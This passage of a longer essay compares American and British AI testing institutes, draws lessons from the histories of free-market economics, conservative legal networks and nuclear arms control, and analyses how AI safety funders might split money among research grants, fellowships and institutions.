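The president's new Super Intelligence Force further complicates the arrangement. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The administration has refused to release key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

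The Commerce Department does not appear to have announced a permanent director by early December 2026. At that time, the American and British bodies compared as follows.

| | United States: CAISSI | Britain: AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department; apparently no law of its own | Part of the science and technology department; apparently no law of its own |
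| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements, including with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary cooperation, including from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Output in 2026 | Reports on Chinese models and some technical guidance; most tests of American models unpublished | Regular research, tests and software |

The budgets are the clearest difference. If an employee costs $200,000 a year in salary and overhead, $10 million pays for 50 people and leaves nothing for computing power. Congress had already limited the original institute to about $10 million in 2024, so the renaming did not cause this shortage. The British figure in the table is calculated from the Associated Press's statement that the American budget is about one-eighth of the British one.

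The two governments' research bodies differ less in their access to AI models than in their budgets. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had given both governments' researchers access to their models, and that the researchers had found previously unknown weaknesses. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the American center has renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directions. The companies could withdraw from their arrangements with either government.

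The British institute, AISI, has used its larger budget to publish much more. In June 2026 alone, it announced a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI, a release of engineering software and a joint statement with Germany. The US government's CAISI also used Inspect, the institute's free testing software, for part of the GLM-5.2 assessment. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished *New York Times* profile, describes the institute as becoming a model for other countries.

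The British institute's greater openness seems to come from money and from ministers who have so far wanted it to publish, rather than from stronger legal protection. In November 2024 Kyle promised legislation to put the institute at arm's length from ministers, but no such law has followed. A British minister who wanted to stop the institute's reports could probably do so about as easily as the White House did. A change of government could test whether the staff and their habits are enough to preserve this openness.

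### Whether repurposing saved the institutes

Some supporters of the American center think the new name was a reasonable concession to keep it open. Trump had revoked the Biden order most closely associated with the original institute, and in February 2025 reporters learned that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of recent hires, a serious threat to an institute barely a year old. An organization called the AI Safety Institute would have been an easy target. The Commerce Secretary gave Republicans a reason to keep it by recasting it as a center for standards, innovation and national security.

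Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change in 2025. He said the center's new focus recognized that innovation and security "must go hand in hand", and asked lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority. Budd's letter a year later suggests the strategy worked with at least one Republican. OpenAI also lobbied for the center, though companies may prefer a small civilian tester to security agencies that could delay their releases.

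The strongest evidence for this view is that the center was still there to test models when Mythos alarmed the White House in 2026. If the administration had abolished the institute in 2025, its researchers might have continued testing at companies or nonprofits, but they would have lost the taskforce that connected them to the security agencies.

Nobody can show that the institute would have closed under its old name. The administration might have kept it anyway, because officials wanted to know how Chinese models compared with American ones. The argument that renaming kept an institute open is even weaker in Britain, because the government that changed the name already supported the institute.

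No law fixed the center's purpose, so the Commerce Secretary could save it by changing that purpose, but officials could also stop its reports a year later. Carson's request for more authority would have addressed this weakness, but the center still has a small budget and depends on voluntary agreements.

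## What the history of economics, law and arms control suggests

America's testing center for AI is less than four years old, so nobody can yet say whether its people, its methods or its place in the government will last longest. Three older movements have had decades to produce results. Free-market economics is a standard example of influence through ideas, and the American conservative legal movement is a standard example of influence through a network of people. Nuclear arms control is a good case for studying the influence of institutions because it left behind treaties, agencies and foundation programs.

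Much of the evidence comes from *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017). Muehlhauser wrote it for Open Philanthropy, which wanted lessons for the young field of AI risk, and he included fields that stalled. He describes his accounts, except for a longer study of bioethics, as impressions from quick reading.

### Hayek's theory of influence

In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that socialism started with theorists and that workers adopted it only after long persuasion. He thought the theorists reached the public through "secondhand dealers in ideas", such as journalists, teachers, ministers and novelists. These people were rarely experts, so they judged a new idea by how well it fitted their general picture of the world, which favored broad, abstract ideas over detailed ones.

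Hayek thought the owners of institutions had little control over which ideas those institutions spread. Newspapers owned by capitalists, he argued, had moved opinion toward socialism because their staff believed in it. He wrote that general acceptance of a set of beliefs was "almost automatic and irresistible" once the more active intellectuals had accepted it.

In Hayek's theory, ideas shape politics through a large class of people, few of them individually important. His evidence was that socialist ideas had dominated intellectual life in Germany, Britain and France before they dominated politics. He thought American intellectuals had reached the same stage after the Second World War, and that it was only a matter of time before their politicians followed. But thirty years later the United States elected Ronald Reagan. Hayek could answer that his own movement had changed enough minds by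 then, but that would mean the process could be resisted.

Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* had already shown how little a mass readership could achieve by itself. The Book-of-the-Month Club distributed 600,000 copies of a condensed version, according to the Dallas Fed (1999), and Hayek became better known to the public than John Maynard Keynes. But academics turned cool toward him, and in 1945 British voters elected a Labour government that wanted many of the policies he had attacked.

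Hayek therefore aimed at intellectuals. Twenty-six scholars and writers had met in 1938 to discuss how to revive economic liberalism, and in 1947 he started the Mont Pelerin Society to continue the effort. He persuaded donors to support academics and writers for the long term without expecting quick political results. Antony Fisher, a British businessman who had read the condensed book, cofounded the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a London think tank, in 1955. The IEA (2016) has since published the condensed book and the 1949 essay in one volume. Fisher's case combines all three channels, because he was a person who took up an idea and helped build an institution to spread it.

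### The inflation of the 1970s

In the 1970s prices and unemployment rose together, and many people concluded that Keynes's followers had failed. Free-market economists had an alternative ready, and they were soon advising Chile's government. Paul Volcker took over the US central bank, and voters elected Margaret Thatcher and then Ronald Reagan, more than 40 years after the 1938 meeting.

The rival view is that the inflation created the demand for new policies, and governments would have changed course whatever Hayek had written. This is convincing for monetary policy, since a central bank facing high inflation has reason to raise interest rates under almost any theory, and Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, appointed Volcker. It is less convincing for privatization, because selling state-owned companies is not an obvious cure for rising prices.

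Many people blamed free-market policies for the 2008 financial crisis, but Muehlhauser notes that no competing system was ready to replace them, and they remained influential. That suggests a crisis changes policy much more when someone has prepared an alternative.

But free-market policies also suited large companies and rich people, and Muehlhauser thinks this may be the biggest single reason for the movement's success. The side with wealthy supporters came out ahead after both crises, so we can't tell from these two cases how much having an idea prepared helped and how much the wealthy supporters did.

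### A network of conservative lawyers

The standard history of the legal movement is Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), which Muehlhauser summarizes at length. The movement's most successful branch was law and economics, which judges legal rules by their costs, benefits and incentives. The field developed at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Hayek had arranged the funding that brought Aaron Director, one of the field's founders, to Chicago, so the economic and legal movements are not independent tests of what works.

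Basic economic ideas gave early researchers in law and economics an easy start. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled getting tenure by pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Someone would probably have brought such ideas into law before long.

Henry Manne, a law professor, did much of the organizing for law and economics. He ran economics seminars for law professors, created the first law-school center for the subject and started a fellowship for economists who wanted law degrees. Of its 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts. The Olin Foundation learned about the subject from Manne and became its largest funder. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programs, other schools felt they had to keep up, and between 1986 and 1989 Olin paid for programs at eight more. Conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on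 the subject between 1985 and 1989, a modest sum given its effect on American law schools.

Other conservative legal projects did badly at first. Donors funded regional public-interest law firms, but the firms depended on local businesses, which abandoned free-market principles whenever government help was profitable. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticized this strategy in a report for the Scaife Foundation, and many donors gradually changed what they funded. A second group of firms, which specialized by issue, won important Supreme Court cases that the first group had not. The two groups had similar donors and general aims, so their different results are fairly good evidence that institutional design mattered. The later firms also faced different courts, which may explain part of their success.

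Conservative law students started the Federalist Society in the early 1980s. It organizes debates and conferences, where members meet future colleagues and employers. Teles describes the resulting network as a by-product, because people came mainly out of interest in the arguments. The network helped Republican administrations find sympathetic lawyers for government posts and judgeships. Decades of debate also changed the movement's ideas, including its theory of how judges should read the Constitution.

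The network could not put anyone on a federal court by itself, because presidents nominate federal judges. Republican election victories are therefore an obvious rival explanation for the courts' move to the right, and it is hard to separate their effect from the influence of ideas in a narrative history.

### Judges who took an economics course

Manne's course for sitting judges allows a better test. Between 1976 and 1998, federal judges could spend two weeks studying economics at a beachside hotel, with all expenses covered and families welcome. Business-friendly foundations and companies paid for much of it. Milton Friedman taught there, but so did the liberal economist Paul Samuelson, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg was among the judges who praised it. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

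Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, linked attendance records to about 200,000 appeals court decisions and a million criminal sentences. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. In simplified form, their model is:

Decision = judge's usual tendency + court's tendency that year + γ × attended + error

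"Attended" is 1 after a judge has taken the course and 0 before, so γ (gamma) measures the change that followed. Suppose a judge voted against government agencies in 40% of cases before the course and 60% afterwards, while a colleague who had not yet taken it moved from 35% to 39% over the same years. The estimated effect would be 16 percentage points, the judge's 20-point rise minus the colleague's 4-point rise. The actual estimate was about the same size.

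Courts mostly assign cases at random, which makes the comparison fairer because judges who had taken the course did not receive systematically different ones. Manne also admitted judges in the order they applied, and until the late 1980s he had more applicants than places, so the exact year a judge attended was partly a matter of luck. The researchers left out judges who never attended, because their decisions were already following a different trend.

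| Outcome | Change after the course | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations, and about 0.5 before 1987 | Faded in the long run |
| Votes against labor and environmental agencies | Up 16–17 percentage points | Votes may have been shifting before the course |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | Up 30 points within six years, but only 5 in the lowest estimate | Experts had coded only 5% of cases |
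| Prison sentences | 6 points more likely | Clearest in the first two years |
| Antitrust rulings | No clear change | Very few cases |

A standard deviation is a measure of how much opinions normally vary, so the early change in language was substantial.

The course's content seems to have mattered. Judges used more economic concepts but not more statistical language. Prison sentences became more likely for crimes other than drug offenses, while the increase for drug offenses was smaller and uncertain. That fits the lectures, since Friedman usually began by arguing that drugs should be legal. The evidence of an effect is weakest in antitrust, the subject Manne had stressed when raising money from large companies.

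This is stronger evidence than a history of the movement because it follows the same people in the same jobs. New Republican appointments can't explain why judges already on the bench changed their decisions. Following the same judges also avoids the question of who else would have taken the job, a question that makes it hard to measure the effect of AI safety fellowships.

The study still has weaknesses. In most versions of the analysis, votes on agency cases showed a trend in the three years before attendance, so some judges may have been changing their views anyway. The trend disappeared when the researchers controlled for how many colleagues had attended. The agency result also holds only when each judge's year gets equal weight, not when each case does, while the sentencing result holds either way.

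In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues reported that judges picked up economic language from trained colleagues, and in a later draft they reported more lenient antitrust rulings. In the accepted version, they found little evidence for either.

The researchers estimate that the course could account for 10% of the rise in judicial conservatism. Conservative voting rose by 20 points, and multiplying their lowest estimate of the course's effect, 5 points, by the 40% of judges who attended gives 2 of those points. Using their short-run estimate of 30 points would give 60%. Even the 10% is uncertain, but it would be a large effect for a two-week course.

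The study shows that the course changed decisions, but it can't fully separate ideas from people. The organizers kept in touch with judges afterwards and invited them to more events. Republican appointees who attended were also more likely to join the Federalist Society, so some of the effect may have come from new friends.

### The experts behind arms control

Nuclear arms control seeks agreements that make war less likely or less destructive, even between enemies who keep their weapons. *The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler 1992) gives much of the credit for this idea to an American "epistemic community", a group of experts who share beliefs about causes and effects and want governments to act on them. Nobody had experienced a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on theories and models supplied by these experts.

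The physicist Leo Szilard anticipated many of the ideas behind arms control about a decade before they became prominent. He was never in the government's main circle of strategists, but Adler thinks he had considerable influence through people who were. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting at the Pugwash Conferences in 1957. In 1961, Jerome Wiesner, one of the arms control experts, became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Congress created an arms control agency. The ideas gained advocates in government and an institution at almost the same time.

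In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited defenses against missiles. Arms control experts reasoned that a country with good defenses might risk striking first, so both sides would be safer if each could retaliate. Politicians don't naturally give up defenses, so the treaty's content suggests that the experts had some influence.

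*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that President Nixon's administration used arms control to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage together. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) credits an understanding that American and Soviet officials reached between 1964 and 1966 with opening the way to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The understanding denied West Germany its own nuclear weapons, which suited both governments for reasons that had little to do with arms control theory. Officials had also learned from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which gave both governments another reason to cooperate.

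The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that President Clinton tried to amend the treaty so that the United States could build a limited defense, and that his successor, George W. Bush, abandoned it. A treaty is a much stronger institution than an executive order, but this one also depended on presidents who wanted to keep it.

### When a major funder left

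Wiesner later helped the MacArthur Foundation start a program on peace and security. He recruited the program's first director, Ruth Adams, from Pugwash, according to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. The foundation became one of the main supporters of research and advocacy on nuclear risks. It gave about $100 million between 2015 and 2020 and, by its own estimate, provided around 45% of philanthropic funding for groups doing this work.

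After a midpoint review of its strategy, MacArthur announced in 2021 that it would leave the nuclear field. It made a final set of 52 grants worth about $30 million, partly to help groups find other donors. Michael Krepon wrote in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that people like him could not have made a career of arms control without such foundations. In Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees said the nuclear field had the most acute difficulties of those MacArthur was leaving.

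The MacArthur Foundation's own evaluation, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*, was more encouraging. It found that many of the field's core organizations had made progress in securing new money, but acknowledged that the program had ended at a "sensitive moment", when nuclear risks were rising. The foundation has a reason to stress that its exit was responsible, just as grantees have a reason to stress the damage.

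Neither account measures the exit's effect on nuclear policy, which would be hard to isolate because relations between the United States and Russia were worsening for other reasons. The exit is better evidence about people and organizations, since it shows that a field can exist for decades and still depend on a few donors for its salaries.

AI safety also depends heavily on one funder. Open Philanthropy accounts for 43% of the philanthropic money in the July 2026 dataset of the field's history, close to MacArthur's share of nuclear funding. Open Philanthropy could replace some of FTX's money when it disappeared, but it is less clear who would replace Open Philanthropy.

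### Fields that stalled

All three movements had workshops, fellowships and committed donors, but so did some fields that achieved little. Muehlhauser looked at cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope that future doctors can revive them, and at molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines. By about 2015, after half a century of cryonics, companies had frozen only about 250 people. Eric Drexler had promoted molecular nanotechnology since the 1980s, but the American government largely excluded him when it created its National Nanotechnology Initiative. The term "nanotechnology" spread, but most of the money went to more conventional chemistry and materials science rather than to Drexler's program.

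In both fields, advocates sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of scientists in neighboring subjects, who then worked to keep them out. According to one cryonicist, researchers who study living tissue at low temperatures blocked cryonics supporters from joining their professional societies.

Muehlhauser isn't sure these mistakes made much difference, because the central goals may have been too hard to achieve. Early publicity can't be fatal by itself either. Hayek also reached a mass audience early and annoyed academics, and his ideas still gained influence. But he was already an established economist, and rich people stood to benefit from his ideas.

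The success of bioethics is more informative because its history includes a comparison between countries. In the 1960s, new treatments and scandals raised ethical questions that American medical associations largely declined to answer. Philosophers and theologians answered them instead, with roughly $10–20 million from foundations and other early funders through the 1970s. In 1972, no medical school that replied to a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did.

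European doctors faced much the same technology as American ones, and similar ideas and events, but bioethicists had less influence in Europe because doctors' associations kept control of medical ethics. American doctors left that job to others. Their situation resembled AI safety before about 2015, when few established researchers wanted to take up the subject.

Environmentalism grew with less central planning. Major environmental groups had almost no part in writing or passing the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, and at first didn't consider it very important. They later realized that its vague language let them sue agencies, and judges interpreted the law broadly. It became one of the movement's greatest successes, but a study of only the movement's strategy would miss it.

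### Where AI safety differs

The older movements mostly had more time. The starting points in the table are debatable, since one could date each movement from an earlier book or a later organization.

| Change | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-market economics | Scholars' meeting, 1938 | Reagan's election, 1980 | 42 years |
| Economics training for judges | First course, 1976 | 40% of federal judges trained, 1990 | 14 years |
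| Nuclear arms control | First Pugwash conference, 1957 | ABM Treaty, 1972 | 15 years |
| AI safety frameworks | First company policy, September 2023 | California law in force, January 2026 | 2 years and 4 months |

The safety framework moved faster partly because only a few companies had to adopt it first, and they could do so without a vote. They could also change it quickly. Anthropic, for example, removed its promise to pause less than two months after the California law took effect.

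Private control also makes persuasion less durable. A federal judge who changed her mind in Manne's course had a job for life and could apply the idea the following week. A safety researcher can persuade colleagues for years and then lose the job, as three did at OpenAI this fall. The governments that signed arms control treaties owned the weapons, but a government that signs an AI treaty would have to make companies obey it, and those companies would employ most of the people who understand the models.

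Rules that delay a profitable AI model lack the rich sponsors that free-market ideas had. Environmental groups had the same problem and responded by recruiting a mass membership. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. AI safety has relied much more on a few large donors, and on experts whose connections became a political liability in Washington.

The field may not have decades to train a generation of officials and wait for them to reach senior posts. Anthropic said in November that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If progress continues at a similar rate, people who already hold important jobs matter more than students who might hold them in 2045. The judges study is encouraging because established professionals changed their decisions soon after a short course. But the judges chose to attend, and no competitor gained anything when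 they changed their minds.

Hayek's followers could also wait for a crisis, because the inflation of the 1970s did great damage but left governments able to try something else. The hacks of 2026 were similarly mild enough that companies and officials could respond with tests and frameworks other people had prepared. A worse accident might leave much less time to adopt them.

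## How to divide money among research grants, fellowships and institutions

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, committed $352 million in August 2026. Donors on that scale have to choose among research, people and institutions before anyone has settled which has done the most.

### Who is paying for what

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its capacity-building team has 11 staff, a third of the foundation's AI grantmaking capacity, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The team gave away $150 million or more in 2025. If that is part of the year's $351 million, about two fifths of the money went to courses, fellowships, events and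 similar programs.

The largest recent grants have gone to research organizations. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. A further $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an AI safety institute. The institute hopes to hire 10–30 mathematicians by January, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

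These grants are hard to sort by channel. The money for Resolution pays for research, but it is also a bet on Irving and creates an organization that could outlast him. A donor who recorded it only as a research grant would underestimate how much they spend on people and institutions.

Figures for other funders come from *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). Many are rough estimates, and the bulletin may count some money twice when one funder gives through another.

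| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons, a shared platform for donors | None | $20 million |
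| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Coefficient Giving's share of these totals would fall from about 75% to 56%. The Longview estimate is especially uncertain, because the compiler doubled the growth in the first half of the year.

Governments also pay for research. Britain's Alignment Project began with £15 million and had grown to more than £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts typical grants at £50,000 to £1 million per project and quotes OpenAI's assurance that its money doesn't influence the choice of projects.

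America's testing center has a yearly budget of $10 million. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit about 100 times that to AI safety this year.

### Why past credit doesn't settle the next dollar

The value of more money depends on what is scarce now. Even if institutions turned out to have produced most of AI safety's influence, a donor couldn't conclude that they should get the next dollar, because somebody else might already be funding them while good researchers went without grants.

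An invented formula shows how this works. The amounts are in millions of dollars, and the exponents describe how strongly value responds to each kind of spending:

Value = research^0.3 × people^0.4 × institutions^0.3

Spending 10% more on people, for example, raises value by about 4%. A funder with $100 million should keep moving money to whichever area would gain most from another million. The fractional gain is roughly that area's exponent divided by the millions already spent there. If nobody else is giving, the best split is $30 million for research grants, $40 million for fellowships and $30 million for institutions, because another million would then add about 1% in any of the three areas (0.3 ÷ 30, or 0.4 ÷ 40).

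Now suppose governments already spend $60 million on institutions.

| Situation | Total for research | Total for people | Total for institutions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder alone, best split | 30 | 40 | 30 | 33.7 |
| Governments add 60, funder keeps the same split | 30 | 40 | 90 | 46.8 |
| Governments add 60, funder adjusts | 43 | 57 | 60 | 53.2 |

In the last row, the funder gives institutions nothing, because another million would add only 0.5% there, compared with about 0.7% if it went to research or people. Adjusting the split gets the funder 14% more value from the same money.

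The best gift to institutions falls from $30 million to nothing across the three rows, but each channel's credit for the result stays the same. The formula gives zero if any channel is missing, so in every row each channel has a removal credit of 100% and a Shapley value of a third.

The best split depends on whether government money buys the same things the funder's would. If only $20 million of the $60 million paid for tests that the public could learn from, and the rest were of no use to the funder, it would do best to give 36% of its own money to research, 48% to people and 16% to institutions. New donors could also change the split. If they put $200 million into research and nothing into people or institutions, and governments spent nothing, the funder would do best to leave research to them and give 57% of its money to people and 43% to institutions.

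Nobody has measured the exponents for AI safety. With exponents of 0.3 for research, 0.2 for people and 0.5 for institutions, the funder would still give institutions $20 million on top of the governments' $60 million. The formula also assumes that every dollar helps a little, but if a testing center needs $10 million to open, the first $3 million may achieve nothing useful.

### The case for capacity-building

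Asya Bergal, who wrote *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, is a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team. She joined the foundation in 2021 and at first split her time between that team and technical safety grants. She moved to capacity-building full time, partly because she thought that team had several times the impact of the technical grants, "maybe an order of magnitude" more. She thinks technical grant opportunities have improved a good deal since then, but still considers capacity-building badly underrated.

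She starts from what people often call the multiplier argument. You could spend a little time on safety work yourself, or use the same time to get an equally talented friend to spend a career on it. The second choice nearly doubles your lifetime impact.

Bergal names two premises, one about how good your own work would have been and one about how easy it is to persuade people as talented as you. Her surveys and career histories are mainly evidence for the second. The argument also depends on whether the person you persuade finds useful work and whether they would have entered the field anyway.

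Suppose three months of recruiting has a one in ten chance of adding a 30-year career. The expected gain is three years of work, 12 times the time spent recruiting. If only three years remain before the decisions that matter, the gain falls to 0.3 years, barely more than the three months spent. If half of such recruits would have joined anyway, it falls to 0.15 years, and the recruiter would have contributed more by doing safety work. With ten years left, recruiting would still add twice as much work as the recruiter could have done in those three months, even if half the recruits would have joined anyway. These figures are invented, but they show that the amount of work gained by recruiting someone can vary widely.

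Bergal admits that she has no rigorous way to compare capacity-building with direct work, which can also attract people by showing that there is something important to do. Still, she thinks many new hires at organizations such as Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could help start a leading capacity-building organization, and would achieve more that way.

### MATS or Redwood

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told Bergal that MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies for getting more technical safety research. MATS trains many people under different mentors, while Redwood employs a team to pursue its own research. He thought it very unclear which had worked better, but called MATS "at the very least competitive". He also said events had discredited a rule of thumb by which people would have decided against working on MATS early.

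This carries some weight because the head of a research organization is conceding something to a different approach, but it is still one person's impression. Shlegeris also didn't go as far as Bergal did on staffing, saying he didn't know how many of those hires were able to start such an organization.

MATS and Redwood are also partly complements. Adam Kaufman met Shlegeris at a student retreat, did MATS at Redwood, and took time off from university to work there. Redwood supplied the mentoring MATS needed, and through MATS it could see Kaufman work before hiring him. A donor who funded only one would probably get less from it.

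### Objections to training more people

The most practical objection to funding more fellowships is that the field can't use many more beginners, because it has too few senior researchers to supervise them. If one senior researcher can supervise four juniors, a program with 120 graduates a year requires 30 more supervisors every year, unless earlier graduates move up or leave. Paying for another fellowship would then help less than paying experienced researchers to teach. MATS's interviews with employers also suggest that fellows have trouble getting the jobs that put safety research into AI companies' products, because companies usually fill them with their own engineers.

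One commenter on Bergal's essay expected that about half of the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems' ability to do AI research. Another asked whether short timelines were a reason to prefer direct work to capacity-building. Bergal answered that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. She conceded, though, that short timelines weaken the case for programs aimed at high school students. Others pointed out that the field also needs policy researchers, managers and people who can explain the risks, although research skill may still help newcomers find mentors.

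Bergal says recruiting programs can also do harm by misrepresenting ideas, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, or giving influence to someone who makes things worse. She counts Sam Bankman-Fried's actions among the serious harms, but still believes the benefits have been larger. A commenter thought some programs were predictably very good and others predictably very bad. As a rough test, the commenter suggested that the good ones put people in jobs where they help others understand what is happening, while the bad ones mostly move people into places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power.

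A related worry is that trainees will end up making AI more capable. One defense is that a program can still improve the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers. In a hypothetical field with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each group lowers the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But a better ratio doesn't prove that the program helped, because the additional capabilities researchers might also leave less time to solve the safety problems. The commenter who reported MATS's alumni figures guessed that one new safety researcher could offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps only ten. If either guess is right, MATS's safety researchers far more than offset its capabilities researchers.

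Bergal's team paid for many of the programs she recommends, and she wrote the essay to encourage people to work on such projects. MATS has a similar conflict of interest in reporting what employers need, since it runs a training program and depends on donations from Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Their evidence may well be sound, but a funder about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars could afford an outside study.

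### How a deadline changes the choice

A fellowship's budget doesn't include its graduates' later salaries. When the same few foundations fund both fellowships and most nonprofit employers, they often end up paying those salaries too.

The hypothetical fellowship described earlier costs $50,000 per place, or about $417,000 for each additional researcher. Training takes a year, and graduates then cost $200,000 a year to employ. The alternative in this example is to hire an experienced researcher from another field, who can start immediately and costs $300,000 a year.

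| | Three years left | Ten years left |
|---|---|---|
| Years of work after training | 2 | 9 |
| Training cost per year of work | $208,500 | $46,300 |
| Training and salary per year of work | $408,500 | $246,300 |
| Experienced researcher per year of work | $300,000 | $300,000 |

The fellowship looks cheaper in both cases when salaries are left out, but once they are included, it is cheaper only if the decisions are more than about five years away. With three years left before the decisions, a year of a graduate's work would cost about $352,000 even if training took three months. In the table, a year of a beginner's work also counts as much as a year of an experienced researcher's, which favors the fellowship.

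In the allocation formula, a higher price for people reduces how many the funder can support, but doesn't change the best share of the budget to spend on them. A deadline changes that share only if it also changes how much each channel matters. A funder that expects decisions in three years might therefore still spend $40 million on people, but put most of it into experienced researchers and officials.

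Coefficient Giving has set up a team to plan for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of dates. This division is reasonable, because it would be harmful to stop training people altogether if transformative AI turned out to be ten years away.

### Funding people or projects

A funder also has to decide how much freedom to give the people it supports. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied this question in the life sciences. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chooses scientists, supports them for years, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American government funder of medical research, more often pays for a defined project and is less forgiving when the project goes badly.

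HHMI picks scientists who are already doing very well, so simply comparing them with other scientists would mostly measure how well HHMI chooses. The researchers compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They gave more weight to award winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and measured how each group's output changed over time.

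In the main estimates, HHMI support raised the number of papers investigators published by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also moved into new subjects more often. They had more failures too, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' age.

The comparison can adjust only for recorded differences, and HHMI's judges may have seen promise that didn't show in researchers' earlier papers. HHMI's money and prestige could also explain some of the gain. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the HHMI program as a whole than for freedom alone.

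The study supports long, flexible grants to researchers with a strong record, which is roughly what Irving and Redwood received. It doesn't show that training beginners works, since the scientists in both groups were already successful. It also doesn't show that people are the main channel, because it measured influential papers, and a grant to a person can have its effect through an idea.

Funders who copy HHMI also have to accept the failures that come with its approach. Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after first talking to him, which it could do only because it trusted his ability. It would make little sense to decide that quickly and then cancel the grant after one disappointing year.

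### Several donors with the same investments

Having several donors protects a grantee if one leaves, but many AI safety donors' wealth depends on the value of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns a large stake in OpenAI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links a possible $40 billion a year in new giving to two companies' share listings. Anthropic has since completed its listing.

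Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million by mid-November. Tuna said they wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", and they intend any large return to go to philanthropy. A rise in Anthropic's value would still leave more money for grants, possibly including some to organizations that assess Anthropic.

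In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Claude estimated the chance of this at 10%, and one person Chen consulted suspected it was higher. If a fellowship had three donors and all of them cut their giving by 80% after such a crash, it would lose 80% of its income, as it would if it had only one donor. According to another comment in the essay, money might matter less then, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly, but staff could still lose their salaries.

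Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million across all its causes in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. A grantee's security depends on where those donors' wealth comes from as well as how many there are.

Lightcone Commons tries to get several donors to work together. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi (2026) explains that each donor states how much they value further money for each applicant. The donors then take turns giving to the applicant they value most at that point, and those with similar preferences share the cost. This makes it harder for a donor to hold back in the hope that another will pay. Zvi isn't a neutral judge of the platform, because he is an evaluator in the first round and evaluators get 2% of the money that follows their advice.

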